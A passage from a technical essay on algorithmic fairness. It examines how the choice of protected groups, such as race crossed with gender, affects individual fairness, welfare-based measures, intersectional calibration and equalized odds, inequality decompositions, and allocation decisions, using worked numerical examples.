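Most fairness formulas use a letter for the protected attribute, so a tester can replace race with gender or disability without changing anything else. Wang argues that this often goes wrong. One set of tests for language models applied stereotypes such as "Women should not be in the STEM fields" to every group. It therefore counted "Asians should not be in the STEM fields" as a stereotype, although the actual stereotype is closer to the opposite.

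Older methods have similar limits. The Bogardus scale measures prejudice partly by asking whether someone would marry a member of another group. It can detect racial prejudice but can miss sexism, because a sexist heterosexual man may still be willing to marry a woman. Race and gender also differ in how to count people whom the usual categories leave out. Counting a multiracial person in two racial groups may be informative, but counting a nonbinary person as both a man and a woman may be harmful.

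Crossed partitions have this problem too, since crossing race with gender treats them as interchangeable inputs. Wang asks for an explicit justification each time someone applies a method designed for one attribute to another, but does not conclude that every attribute needs its own method. A measure of pay gaps by gender may work well for disability, and reusing it can draw attention to people whom researchers have neglected.

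### Treating similar people similarly

A third approach starts from the idea that we owe fairness to individuals. Dwork and colleagues assume a *similarity metric*, which assigns each pair of people $x$ and $y$ a distance $d(x,y)$ between 0 and 1 for the task at hand. If $p_x$ is the probability that person $x$ receives the favourable decision, their rule for a yes-or-no decision is

$$|p_x - p_y| \le d(x,y) \quad \text{for every pair of people}$$

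If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other must have a chance of between 60% and 80%. The decisions involve chance because a strict cutoff would give nearly identical people on either side of it completely different outcomes. The lender can choose the most profitable rule that satisfies the condition. At least one such rule always exists, since the lender could give everyone the same chance.

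The rule doesn't use groups, but it depends on a metric for how different two people are. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of a company that must choose two of three applicants. The first has a bachelor's degree and the second a master's, and both have a year's experience. The company has to decide how far apart these two are, and whether the first is closer to the second than to the third. With 1,000 applicants, there are 499,500 such pairs. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) points out that a method that learns the distances only from a sample can't guarantee the rule for every pair.

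Dwork and colleagues say that justifying the metric is one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They imagine that a regulator or civil rights organisation might propose one, which the public could then debate and improve. They also note that lenders and colleges already use rough metrics, such as credit scores and combinations of grades and test scores, often without publishing them.

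Choosing a good metric may also require information about groups. Suppose the most talented students in one community study engineering, while the most talented in another study finance. An employer who treats all finance graduates alike will pick the wrong people from the first community. Dwork and colleagues trace this kind of mistake to ignoring which group people belong to. Causal models that treat racial categories as a partition face a related difficulty. Critics cited by Hanna and colleagues argue that race shapes so much of a person's life that it makes no sense to imagine two people identical except for race.

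The rule also allows large gaps between groups. If the metric is the difference in credit scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and one group's scores match another's except that each is 0.2 lower, the first group's approval rate can be up to 20 percentage points lower. Dwork and colleagues proved more generally that the largest gap the rule permits equals the *earthmover distance* between the groups, which is the smallest average distance the members of one group would have to move to match the other.

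One of their examples shows how a hostile lender could exploit this. Of 1,000 people, 100 belong to a minority. Low credit scores are held by 90 people in the minority and 90 of the 900 in the majority. The lender shows everyone with a low score an advertisement designed to offend them. It drives away 90% of the minority and 10% of the majority, yet people with similar scores still see the same advertisement.

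Dwork and colleagues offer a second version for such cases. It requires statistical parity between the two groups and similar treatment for similar people within each, while keeping treatment across the groups as close to the original rule as possible. Someone must choose the groups before using it. Dwork and colleagues leave open how to extend it to several overlapping protected groups, such as women and Black people.

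### Judging an allocation by people's welfare

Economists often judge a policy by a *social welfare function*, which combines everyone's wellbeing into one number. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, apply a well-known family of these functions to fairness in algorithms:

$$W_\alpha = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{1-\alpha}\displaystyle\sum_i u_i^{1-\alpha} & \alpha \ge 0,\ \alpha \ne 1 \\[2ex] \displaystyle\sum_i \log u_i & \alpha = 1 \end{cases}$$

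Here $u_i$ is person $i$'s utility, a positive number measuring how well off they are. At $\alpha = 0$, only total utility matters. As $\alpha$ rises, gains to worse-off people count for more, and in the limit only the worst-off person counts.

Chen and colleagues use the function to assess parity. In one of their invented scenarios, members of a disadvantaged group start with less and gain somewhat less from selection, and 60% of the population is selected. Maximising welfare gives equal selection rates at $\alpha = 0.833$. At $\alpha = 1$, a common choice, maximising welfare selects the disadvantaged group at a higher rate, which fits Kong's view of graduate admissions. But equal rates can be too high for the disadvantaged group in a scenario where selection harms some of its members, as when a family takes a mortgage it can't repay and loses its home. If the lender must select 80% of the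 population, no value of $\alpha$ gives parity.

The function also applies to the planner in the first section, who had to choose between two training programmes. If each person's utility is the success rate in their cell, programme X raises Black men from 50 to 70, and programme Y raises Black women from 30 to 46. At $\alpha = 0$ the planner funds X, because 20 points is more than 16. At $\alpha = 1$ the planner compares $\ln(70/50) = 0.34$ with $\ln(46/30) = 0.43$ and funds Y. The choice switches at an $\alpha$ just under 0.5. The planner always prefers funding either programme to funding neither, because anyone's gain raises $W_\alpha$.

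This still requires a choice of groups, but in the data rather than in the fairness measure, because the utilities came from a table that crossed race with gender. If the planner had only averages by race, every Black person would appear to start at 40. X would appear to raise them to 50 and Y to 48, so the planner would fund X at every value of $\alpha$. Chen and colleagues simplify their own model in a similar way, giving everyone in the disadvantaged group the same starting utility. They leave it to future research whether maximising welfare across the whole population would produce reasonable parity for every group, which would remove the need to choose any.

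### Young's defence of comparing groups

In "Equality of Whom?" (2001), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young responded to the case for comparing only individuals by arguing that comparing groups helps to show which inequalities have social causes. A list of individuals' incomes or lifespans shows how unequal people are, but not whether the inequality comes from luck, choice or the way a society works.

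In two hypothetical towns, a tenth of the residents are poor and everyone else is equally well off. The poor are scattered across the population in one town, while in the other they are exactly the town's Black women. A social welfare function gives both towns the same score because it ignores who holds which position. That is attractive if only individual wellbeing matters, but it hides the best reason to investigate the second town, which is that chance would hardly ever produce such a pattern.

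Young was interested in *structural* inequality. *Inequality in political philosophy and in epidemiology* (2014) reports that she meant the limits on people's freedom and material wellbeing that build up from their social positions. In *Five Faces of Oppression* (2014), Young considers not only who gets what but also culture and how institutions make decisions and divide up work. Kong's objection to parity draws heavily on these ideas, so Young's work supports both the criticism of equal rates and the practice of comparing groups.

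Young's approach also partly addresses the instability of categories. Ferguson (2026), in *Justice and the politics of identity*, argues that Young moved away from defining groups by identity because she took their fluidity seriously. A tester does not need to settle what certain people are or how they see themselves to ask whether employers confine them to low-paid work. *Young, Gilbert, and Social Groups*, however, criticises her categories as arbitrary and inconsistent, and contends that she treats some groups as if they had a fixed essence.

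A defender of individual fairness can also ask why a gap between groups should matter if only individuals can suffer. The most convincing answer is that the gap can be evidence of discrimination that comparisons between individuals would miss, so it is worth measuring even if group inequality is not bad in itself. The evidence is not conclusive, since some gaps, such as differences in rates of Tay-Sachs disease, have biological causes. A poor choice of groups can also hide a social cause, as when an average for all women hides how Black women are treated.

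### What would justify a particular partition

Kong's two groups of Asian men are a useful test because no standard list of protected attributes would include "citizen with a West Coast degree." Kong would ask whether a system of oppression, perhaps one involving immigration status, explains why the company promoted so few of them, and would want the men themselves to help answer. Young would accept the partition if it revealed a social cause, such as managers who hire and promote through East Coast alumni networks, but she would have no reason to keep it if the difference came from a few chance resignations.

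Hanna and colleagues would ask whether the categories match the way the harm happens. If managers judge applicants by appearance, the race that managers observe matters more than the race that applicants report. Wang would ask what the test is for, since a legal claim, a study of stereotypes and a check on promotions may each need different groups.

Dwork and colleagues' basic complaint would be that equally promising applicants had different chances, regardless of which coast they studied on. They would accept dividing applicants into groups if comparisons between the groups were unreliable, or if unequal access to resources had left one group's potential undeveloped. Someone who uses a welfare function would accept the division if it helped predict how well off the applicants are or how much they would gain from the job.

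## Whether fairness by race and by gender adds up to fairness for both together

A system can be fair by race and fair by gender but still unfair to Black women, which is why race needs to be crossed with gender. The gerrymandering example shows this for statistical parity, and it is also true for calibration and equalized odds. Under all three conditions, though, a system that is fair to every combination of race and gender is also fair by race and by gender. The proofs are short enough to check by hand.

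### Seven people and a score of two-thirds

Stewart gives an example with seven people. Suppose a lender scores each of them on the chance of repaying a loan.

| Person | Group | Score | Repays? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Black man | 2/3 | No |
| 2 | Black man | 2/3 | Yes |
| 3 | White man | 0 | No |
| 4 | White man | 2/3 | Yes |
| 5 | Black woman | 2/3 | Yes |
| 6 | White woman | 2/3 | No |
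| 7 | White woman | 2/3 | Yes |

Person 3's score of 0 is correct whatever group he is in, so only the score of 2/3 needs checking. It is calibrated for a group if two-thirds of the members who receive it repay.

| Group | People with a score of 2/3 | Share who repay | Calibrated? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black people | 1, 2, 5 | 2/3 | Yes |
| White people | 4, 6, 7 | 2/3 | Yes |
| Men | 1, 2, 4 | 2/3 | Yes |
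| Women | 5, 6, 7 | 2/3 | Yes |
| Black men | 1, 2 | 1/2 | No, too high |
| Black women | 5 | 1 | No, too low |
| White men | 4 | 1 | No, too low |
| White women | 6, 7 | 1/2 | No, too high |

The score is calibrated by race and by gender but wrong for all four combinations of the two. Stewart mentions three of them, but the score is also too low for the white man who receives it. The small numbers don't matter, since replacing each person with a thousand identical people would leave every share the same. Whether the error hurts Black women depends on what the score predicts. A score that is too low keeps a borrower from getting a loan, but if the score predicted reoffending, the same error would help a defendant.

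Stewart's example for equalized odds has eight people, two for each combination of race and gender. In each pair, one person has the property being predicted and the other doesn't. When predictions are scores, the false positive rate is the average score of people without the property, and the false negative rate is one minus the average score of people with it. Black men and white women score 1 if they have the property and 0 if they don't, while Black women and white men all score 1/2. Both error rates are then 1/4 for each race and each gender, but 1/2 for Black women and 0 for white women.

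*Deep Fair Learning* (2025) reports gaps in true positive rates for each attribute separately. It warns that closing all of these gaps does not limit the gap between groups defined by more than one attribute. A small group is especially easy to miss. In this invented example, an employer considers 1,000 qualified applicants.

| | Applicants | Accepted | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black men | 180 | 100 | 56% |
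| Black women | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| White men | 600 | 290 | 48% |
| White women | 200 | 110 | 55% |

The acceptance rate is exactly 50% for Black people, white people, men and women. In each combination of race and gender, the number of people accepted is ten above or below half the group, but a difference of ten changes the rate greatly for Black women and very little for the other groups.

*A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)* (2025) reports the same problem for a simple form of individual fairness, which requires the same result for people who differ only in a protected attribute. A system may meet this requirement for race and for gender separately but not for both together. But if the results must be exactly equal, this can happen only when some combination of race and gender is missing from the comparison. Suppose the data include a white woman who otherwise matches both a Black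 woman and a white man. She must get the same result as each of them, so their results must match too. If the rule allows small differences, they can add up, so a 5-point difference for race and another for gender could make a 10-point difference for both.

### From the crossed groups back to race and gender

Suppose a score is calibrated for Black men and for Black women. Among those who score 0.7, 70% of the men repay and 70% of the women repay, so 70% of all Black people with that score repay, whatever the mix of men and women. Stewart proves that, for any set of partitions, calibration on their crossed partition implies calibration on each of them. The same holds for equalized odds.

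This is the averaging argument that Foulds and colleagues used for differential fairness. Filippi, Zannone and Koshiyama (2023), in *Intersectional Fairness*, apply it to a wider range of measures. In each case

$$r_{\text{Black}} = w\, r_{\text{Black men}} + (1-w)\, r_{\text{Black women}}$$

and only the weight $w$ changes. For acceptance rates, $w$ is the share of men among all Black people. For true positive rates, it is their share among Black people who have the property. For precision, the share of favourable decisions that are correct, it is their share among Black people who got the favourable decision. For all of these rates, splitting groups further can never narrow the gap between the highest and the lowest.

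The formula also reduces computation. Ten two-category attributes define $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ groups, including the whole population, because each attribute can take either value or be ignored. Checking a million records against each group would take about 59 billion steps. Filippi and colleagues instead count the people and favourable decisions in the groups defined by all ten attributes, then add those counts to get the counts for broader groups. The work then grows roughly with the sum of the number of records and the number of groups, rather than their product.

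The guarantee can fail if the tester weights violations by group size, as Kearns and colleagues do. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) gives an example with 40 people, ten in each crossed group. The system accepts nine people in each of the two groups that share one value of an attribute, and one person in each of the other two. Each crossed group contains a quarter of the people, and its acceptance rate differs from the overall rate of 50% by 0.4, so its weighted violation is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. For the single attribute, the paper reports a disparity of 0.4.

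Part of that increase comes from a change of measure, because 0.4 adds up the violations for the attribute's two groups. Each group's violation is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is still double the crossed figure. In general, a coarse group's violation can be as large as the sum of the violations of the groups inside it. So a tester who uses this measure should also check the single-attribute groups, which the conjunctions in the previous approach already include. In the paper's experiments, leaving those groups out of training could make a classifier less fair by single attributes even when it treated the crossed groups fairly.

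### Populations in which only perfect scores pass

Sometimes a score can be calibrated for both race and gender only if it predicts every outcome perfectly. Stewart's smallest example has three people: a Black man who repays, a white man who does not, and a Black woman who repays. If the score had to be calibrated only by gender, the lender could give both men 1/2 and the woman 1. But both Black people repay, so calibration by race requires a score of 1 for each of them and 0 for the only white person, which means predicting all three outcomes perfectly.

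This example is rather special because everyone of the same race has the same outcome. Stewart's other example avoids this by using six people and three partitions.

| Person | Gender | Race | Orientation | Repays? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Man | Black | Gay | Yes |
| 2 | Man | Latino | Straight | Yes |
| 3 | Man | White | Straight | No |
| 4 | Woman | Black | Straight | No |
| 5 | Woman | Latina | Gay | No |
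| 6 | Woman | White | Straight | Yes |

1. Each racial group contains one person who repays and one who does not. If they share a score, it must be 1/2. If their scores differ, each score has to be correct.
2. The same is true of the two gay people, 1 and 5. Person 1 is in the Black pair and person 5 is in the Latino pair, so these two pairs must either both get 1/2 or both get correct scores.
3. If both pairs got 1/2, two men who repay would have that score. At most one man who doesn't repay could share it, so the repayment rate among men with a score of 1/2 would be at least two-thirds. Both pairs must therefore have correct scores.
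4. If the white pair got 1/2, person 3 would be the only man with that score, and he does not repay. So the white pair's scores must be correct too.

Any two of these partitions would leave room for imperfect scores. With race and orientation, for instance, everyone could get 1/2.

Stewart suggests that an imperfect but calibrated score might exist for the races and genders of one year's defendants in Broward County but not for the next year's. This is very unlikely, because a court could give every defendant a score equal to the reoffending rate of their own crossed group. Those scores are calibrated on the crossed partition, and therefore by race and by gender. They are also imperfect if at least one crossed group contains both a person who reoffends and a person who does not. Every crossed group in the two examples above has at most one member, whereas Broward County's data cover thousands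 of defendants. In practice, as Stewart also mentions, nobody knows the rates when the scores are due.

Requiring calibration on the crossed partition also rules out some scores that are calibrated by race and by gender separately. Suppose there are four people, one in each crossed group, and only the Black man and the white woman repay. A score of 1/2 for everyone is calibrated by race and by gender, because half of each race and half of each gender repay. On the crossed partition, each person is a separate group, so calibration requires a score of 1 for the two who repay and 0 for the two who don't.

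### Requiring fairness on every partition

The last example contains the main idea of a general proof. For any person $i$, we can divide the population into two groups, $i$ and everyone else. The first group has only one member, so the share of it with the property is either 1 or 0, and calibration requires $i$'s score to equal that share. This holds for every person, so a score calibrated on every partition, or even just on every partition into two groups, must be perfect.

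Allowing a small tolerance does not solve the problem. Suppose the share of people with the property may differ from the score by up to $\varepsilon$. With the one-person groups, every score must then be within $\varepsilon$ of the correct answer. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, everyone who will reoffend must score at least 0.9 and everyone else at most 0.1, which is far beyond what any risk tool can do.

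A minimum group size doesn't help much either, because the tester checks calibration separately at each score. The tester can put person $i$ in a group with a thousand people who have other scores, and person $i$ is still the only member with that score, which must again be correct. Multicalibration avoids this by restricting the class of groups and letting the tester set aside a small fraction of each group's members.

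The table shows Stewart's results for calibration, equalized odds and a weaker form of calibration that he calls *predictive equity*. Predictive equity requires that, among people with the same score, the share who have the property is the same in every group, but that share need not equal the score.

| Condition on every partition | What it requires | With a tolerance of ε |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration | Every score is correct | Every score is within ε of the correct one |
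| Equalized odds | People with the same outcome have the same score | Scores of people with the same outcome differ by at most ε |
| Predictive equity | People with different outcomes never share a score | The same, for any ε below 1 |

The proof for equalized odds again uses one-person groups. If neither of two people has the property, each person's false positive rate is their score, so their scores must match. Without perfect knowledge of who has the property, the only way to satisfy equalized odds on every partition is to give everyone the same score. A lottery would do this but would ignore everything known about the applicants. If the tester allows a tolerance but checks only partitions into two groups, the scores of people with the same outcome can differ by no more than $2\varepsilon$.

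Tolerance makes no difference to predictive equity because the tester can compare everyone who has the property with everyone who lacks it. If two people with different outcomes share a score, the shares at that score are 1 and 0, the largest gap possible. Stewart thinks such shared scores are very hard to avoid in a large population, but a lender could avoid them by giving everyone a different score, to ten decimal places if necessary, even if the scores predicted poorly. Exact tests on individual scores can therefore mislead, and testers usually group scores into bands.

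Stewart notes that when an audit finds a miscalibrated group, this is not automatic evidence of intentional bias, since every imperfect score is miscalibrated for some group. The case against the system therefore has to depend on which group is affected and how large the error is.

### When single attributes determine the crossed gap

Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, looked for conditions under which a tester could calculate the gap between groups defined by both race and gender from the separate gaps by race and by gender. They measured unfairness by the smallest $\varepsilon$ that satisfies differential fairness. This $\varepsilon$ is the logarithm of the largest ratio between two groups' rates of the same decision.

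Fairness by race and by gender doesn't guarantee fairness for both together, even when race and gender are independent in the population. In the counterexample, a milder form of the gerrymandering example, a system accepts 75% of the people in two of the crossed groups (say, Black men and white women) and 25% of those in the other two. The four groups are the same size, so $\varepsilon$ is 0 for race and for gender separately, but $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ for the crossed groups.

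Molina and Loiseau proved that the single attributes do determine the answer if the attributes are independent in the population and also independent among the people who receive each decision. In that case

$$\varepsilon_{\text{crossed}} = \max_y \sum_k \varepsilon_k(y) \le \sum_k \varepsilon_k$$

Here $\varepsilon_k(y)$ is the largest log ratio between groups of attribute $k$ for decision $y$, and $\varepsilon_k$ is the larger of these values across decisions. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios.

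They acknowledge that these conditions almost never hold by chance. For yes-or-no decisions, the conditions are stricter than they look. Write $r$ for the acceptance rate of a crossed group. Independence among the accepted gives

$$r_{\text{Black men}} \cdot r_{\text{white women}} = r_{\text{Black women}} \cdot r_{\text{white men}}$$

Independence among the rejected gives the same equation for the rejection rates $1-r$. Together, the two equations imply that the two pairs also have equal sums. Two pairs of numbers with the same product and the same sum are the same pair, so either men and women of the same race have equal rates, or Black and white people of the same gender do. The theorem therefore applies only if race or gender makes no difference to the decision.

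A version that counts only favourable decisions is more useful, because it doesn't require independence among the rejected. The employer with two interviews, from the discussion of compounded disadvantages, satisfies this version because the ratio is 1.2 by race and 1.2 by gender, and the crossed ratio is exactly 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44.

For cases where independence fails, Molina and Loiseau give a bound that holds with high probability. Imagine choosing a decision at random, in proportion to how often it occurs, then choosing two people who received it and comparing their groups' rates of that decision. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the log ratio is no larger than

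$$\max_y \sum_k \varepsilon_k(y) + \frac{2\sqrt{2}\, s^*}{\sqrt{\delta}}, \qquad s^* = \left(\sigma^{2/3} + \sigma_y^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}$$

The extra term measures how far the attributes are from independence. For each person, the actual population share of their crossed group is divided by the share it would have if the attributes were independent. The standard deviation of the logarithm of this ratio across people is $\sigma$, and $\sigma_y$ is the same quantity among people who received the same decision. Both are zero when the two independence conditions hold.

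The bound is very loose. In the counterexample, $\sigma = 0$ and $\sigma_y \approx 0.48$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 4.25, which allows one group's rate to be 70 times another's, while the true ratio is 3.

The bound also lets the tester ignore some comparisons. The 20 Black women among the 1,000 applicants would appear in only about 4% of the random draws, so a guarantee that covers 90% of draws could leave them out. Molina and Loiseau accept a similar gap, arguing that a rule that discriminates against one person in a thousand is fair to an extent. This is hard to accept if the people left out belong to a group that has historically faced discrimination.

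The researchers ran their tests on 2,458,285 records from the 1990 US census, using a classifier that predicted poverty. They chose 12 sets of eight attributes for which the data contained enough people to compute the true crossed value. The simple sum over single attributes was reasonably close to that value on average. The bounds were much too high, and the researchers call them not very effective.

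The simple sum may not work as well on other data. On artificial data with ten attributes and randomly generated probabilities, the sum was close to zero even though the crossed groups differed. Molina and Loiseau improve it by merging attributes when there are enough data. For example, they compute one crossed value for race and gender and another for age and disability, then add the two. This captures any interaction within a pair but can miss interactions between pairs.

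### How much inequality each partition reveals

The crossed partition can also show how much inequality a coarser partition misses. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, use an index that economists developed for incomes. If person $i$ receives benefit $b_i$ and the average benefit is $\mu$, the index is

$$E = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\left(\frac{b_i}{\mu}\right)^2 - 1\right]$$

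The index is half the squared coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of people's benefits. It splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. The between-group part is the same index computed after replacing each person's benefit with their group's average.

In the four-cell training example with neither programme, let the benefit be 1 for people who finish the course and 0 for everyone else. Half the population finishes, so total inequality is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2^2 - 1) = 0.5$. The two racial groups finish at rates of 40% and 60%, or 0.8 and 1.2 times the overall rate, so inequality between them is $\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{0.64 + 1.44}{2} - 1\right) = 0.02$.

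| Partition | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Race and gender crossed | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Each person separately | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Speicher and colleagues proved that the between-group part of inequality never falls when the tester crosses one grouping with another, such as race with gender. Total inequality stays the same, but splitting Black people into men and women moves any inequality between those two groups from the within-group part to the between-group part, and none moves the other way.

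In this example, race contributes 0.02 and gender contributes 0, yet the crossed figure is 0.04. The missing 0.02 comes from the interaction between race and gender, the same departure from the sum that illustrated Crenshaw's argument. When the four cells are equal in size, the crossed figure is always the race part plus the gender part plus

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{I}{4\mu}\right)^2$$

where $I$ is the interaction term. Here $I = 30 - 50 - 70 + 50 = -40$ points and $\mu = 50\%$, which gives 0.02. So on this measure, inequality by race and by gender adds up to the crossed inequality only if there is no interaction.

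Other measures, such as the average gap between pairs of groups, can shrink when groups are split further. If a system accepts 60% of both white men and white women and 40% of both Black men and Black women, the gap by race is 20 points. When the groups are divided by both race and gender, four of the six pairs have a gap of 20 points and two have none, so the average gap falls to 13.3 points. A company that reported average gaps could therefore look fairer by splitting its groups further, even though nobody's treatment had changed.

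Speicher and colleagues also applied their index to COMPAS data on 5,786 defendants. They assigned a benefit of 2 to people wrongly predicted not to reoffend, 1 to people predicted correctly and 0 to people wrongly predicted to reoffend. For a logistic regression model, the total index reached almost 0.6 at some cutoffs, while the part between groups defined by race and gender never exceeded about 0.01. The share between groups rose as they added age and combined more attributes.

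That rise is weak evidence of discrimination, because splitting people at random would also tend to increase the share. A small share doesn't rule out a large gap between groups either. In the training example, the crossed groups account for only 8% of the total, although white women's success rate is more than twice Black women's. Most of the total comes from each person either finishing or not.

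The split is more useful for checking what happens after someone tries to reduce a gap. When Speicher and colleagues trained models with progressively tighter limits on the difference in false negative rates between white and non-white defendants, inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily. Over part of the range of limits, total inequality also rose while the gap between the two racial groups shrank.

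## How the partition changes where money and services go

In the first worked example, a planner's choice between two training programmes depended on how the planner divided 400 imaginary people into groups. Bynum and colleagues did a similar calculation with data on New York City's public schools. They asked which schools should get money for a calculus teacher if the aim is to make groups of students as equal as possible. The answer changed when they switched from seven racial and ethnic groups to fourteen groups defined by race and gender.

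### Race as a partition, not a cause

A planner has to predict what the money will do, which requires a causal model. Some of these models treat race as a cause. A 2019 method by Kusner and colleagues, which Bynum and colleagues adapted, compares the predicted result at each school with the predicted result if the school had a different racial make-up. It then looks for the plan with the largest total benefit while capping the advantage any school gets from its racial make-up.

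Critics of such models object that nobody can change a person's race and watch what happens, so it's unclear what the comparison means. A family's economic history may also be part of what race is, in which case a causal arrow between the two would be wrong in either direction.

Bynum and colleagues avoid these problems by using race only to sort the results. Their model predicts a separate outcome for each group at each school, such as the share of Black students there who take a college entrance exam. The only change they simulate is in funding. A school's racial make-up still helps to predict its results, but they never ask what would happen if it were different. The drawback is that their model can't explain why the groups differ.

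### One hundred calculus teachers

The data cover 490 schools in 2017–18. The outcome is the share of students who took the SAT or ACT, a rough proxy for access to college. About 25% of Black, Hispanic and American Indian students took either exam, compared with 40% of Asian students. The researchers assumed that students could also take calculus at any of the five nearest schools, so a grant to one school could help students at another.

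Let $z_i = 1$ if school $i$ gets the money and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\mu_k(z)$ be the expected share of group $k$ across the city who take an exam under plan $z$. With enough money for 100 schools, the problem is

$$\min_{z} \sum_{j<k} |\mu_j(z) - \mu_k(z)| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i z_i \le 100$$

A second version adds a *no-harm constraint*, which requires $\mu_k(z) \ge \mu_k(0)$ for every group, where $\mu_k(0)$ is the group's expected share without funding. The table compares both versions with a plan that simply maximises the total number of exam-takers. All figures except those in the last row are percentage changes in each group's rate.

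| | Least disparity | Least disparity, no harm | Largest total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | +1.76 | +1.78 | +1.21 |
| Hispanic | +0.24 | +0.54 | +0.72 |
| White | +0.42 | +0.74 | +1.48 |
| Asian | +0.10 | +0.11 | +0.63 |
| Pacific Islander | +0.16 | +1.02 | +1.64 |
| American Indian | +5.26 | +5.56 | +3.51 |
| Two or more races | −1.35 | 0 | +0.47 |
| All students | +0.66 | +0.85 | +0.97 |
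| Disparity (1.429 with no funding) | 1.386 | 1.394 | 1.435 |

Maximising the total makes disparity slightly worse than doing nothing, because white students gain more than Black or Hispanic students. Capping the advantage from racial make-up, as Kusner and colleagues do, hardly changes these figures.

The first two columns show levelling down. All seven groups do better under the no-harm plan, but the other plan has the lower disparity.

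Kim, Nethery and colleagues (2026) propose a way to prevent this in *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference*. They first discard any plan if another would help one group without hurting the other, then pick the fairest of the remaining plans. They designed the method for choosing which coal power plants should get equipment that removes sulphur dioxide. Wind carries the pollution to many communities, so cleaning up one plant affects both richer and poorer areas. They use the same two groups throughout, areas with high and low rates of eligibility for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes).

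Under their rule, the planner in the training example would have funded a programme, but which one would still depend on the partition. When people are grouped by race, programme X is at least as good as Y for both groups and better for Black people, so the planner funds X. When they are grouped by gender, X helps only men and Y helps only women, so the first step rules out neither, and the planner funds Y because it leaves a gap of 8 points instead of 10. The planner also funds Y when people are grouped by both race and gender.

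### From seven groups to fourteen

When Bynum and colleagues split each of the seven racial groups by gender, some of the 100 schools on the list stayed, but many were replaced. The schools funded only under the fourteen-group plan had a larger share of girls than those funded only under the seven-group plan, and the share of Black students also differed noticeably.

The formula for disparity helps to explain why the list changes. If $\mu_{(1)}$ is the lowest of $n$ group rates and $\mu_{(n)}$ the highest, the sum of the gaps equals

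$$\sum_{r=1}^{n} (2r - n - 1)\, \mu_{(r)}$$

With seven groups, the multipliers are −6, −4, −2, 0, 2, 4 and 6. As long as the ranking stays the same, raising the lowest group's rate by one point cuts the total by 6 points, raising the middle group's rate does nothing, and raising the highest group's rate adds 6 points. With fourteen groups, the multipliers run from −13 to 13 in steps of two. Suppose the girls in the lowest-ranked racial group have the lowest rate of all, while the boys are near the middle. With seven groups, an extra exam-taker from that racial group counts the same whether a girl or a boy. With fourteen, the girls' multiplier is −13 and the boys' is near zero, so schools with many of these girls become more attractive.

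The totals under the two partitions are not comparable, because seven groups give 21 pairs and fourteen give 91. If boys and girls of each race took the exams at the same rate, crossing race with gender would reveal no new inequality, but the total with no funding would rise from 1.429 to 5.716 because each gap between two races would be counted four times. Averaging over the pairs doesn't make them comparable either, because splitting groups can shrink the average gap, in this example from 6.8 to 6.3 percentage points.

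The measure also ignores the size of the groups. Raising the lowest-ranked group's rate by one percentage point takes five more exam-takers if the group has 500 members and 1,000 more if it has 100,000. Both improvements count equally, so a planner may find it easiest to reduce disparity by helping very small groups. In the table, American Indian students gain the most even under the plan that ignores disparity, so this effect isn't the only reason for their gains.

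Bynum and colleagues present this as a stylised example. Their predictions come from equations fitted to a single year of data, and schools that offer calculus probably differ from other schools in ways the equations miss. The fall in exam-taking among multiracial students is a warning sign, because it's hard to see how a new calculus teacher would cause it. The researchers did not fully check how sensitive the results are to the model, leaving that for later work.

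The effects are also small. The best plan reduces disparity by only 3%, and Black students' gain of 1.76% is less than half a percentage point. Many different lists of 100 schools may do almost equally well. If so, a small error in the predictions could change the list as much as adding gender did. The researchers compare only which schools each plan selects, so we don't know how well the seven-group plan scores on the fourteen groups. The partition affects which schools get the money, but it may not make much difference to how equal the students end up.

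### The cost of parity in travel distance

The choice of groups has much larger effects in *Individual and group fairness in geographical partitioning* (Ryzhov, Carlsson and Zhu, 2025). The researchers divide a region into service areas, one for each school or office, so that average travel distance is as short as possible. They also require that everyone at the same address get the same office, whatever their race, and that every office serve the same mix of groups as the whole region. A 1951 theorem had shown that such a division always exists, but not how to find it.

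In their solution, each office $k$ has an adjustment $w_{k,g}$ for each group $g$. If $c(x,k)$ is the travel distance from address $x$ to office $k$, the household at $x$ goes to the office with the lowest value of

$$c(x,k) - \sum_{g} \Pr(g \mid x)\, w_{k,g}$$

The adjustments work like discounts or surcharges on distance. An office that lacks Asian residents, for example, can offer a discount to addresses in areas where many Asian people live. Neighbours of different races get the same discount because it depends on the local mix of groups. The algorithm finds the right adjustments by simulating residents one at a time and changing the adjustments slightly after each.

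The researchers tested this in the San Fernando Valley in Los Angeles, with 78 school district offices and distances measured along real roads. They first required parity for seven racial groups and then for three: Black people, Asian people and everyone else. The table gives travel distances in kilometres. A tenth of each group travels farther than its 90th percentile distance.

| | Median, nearest office | Median, 7 groups | Median, 3 groups | 90th percentile, nearest office | 90th percentile, 7 groups | 90th percentile, 3 groups |
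| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 2.2 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| Other | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 14.0 | 5.4 |
| Multiracial | 2.0 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 13.5 | 6.9 |
| Asian | 2.2 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Black | 2.2 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 18.4 | 16.6 |
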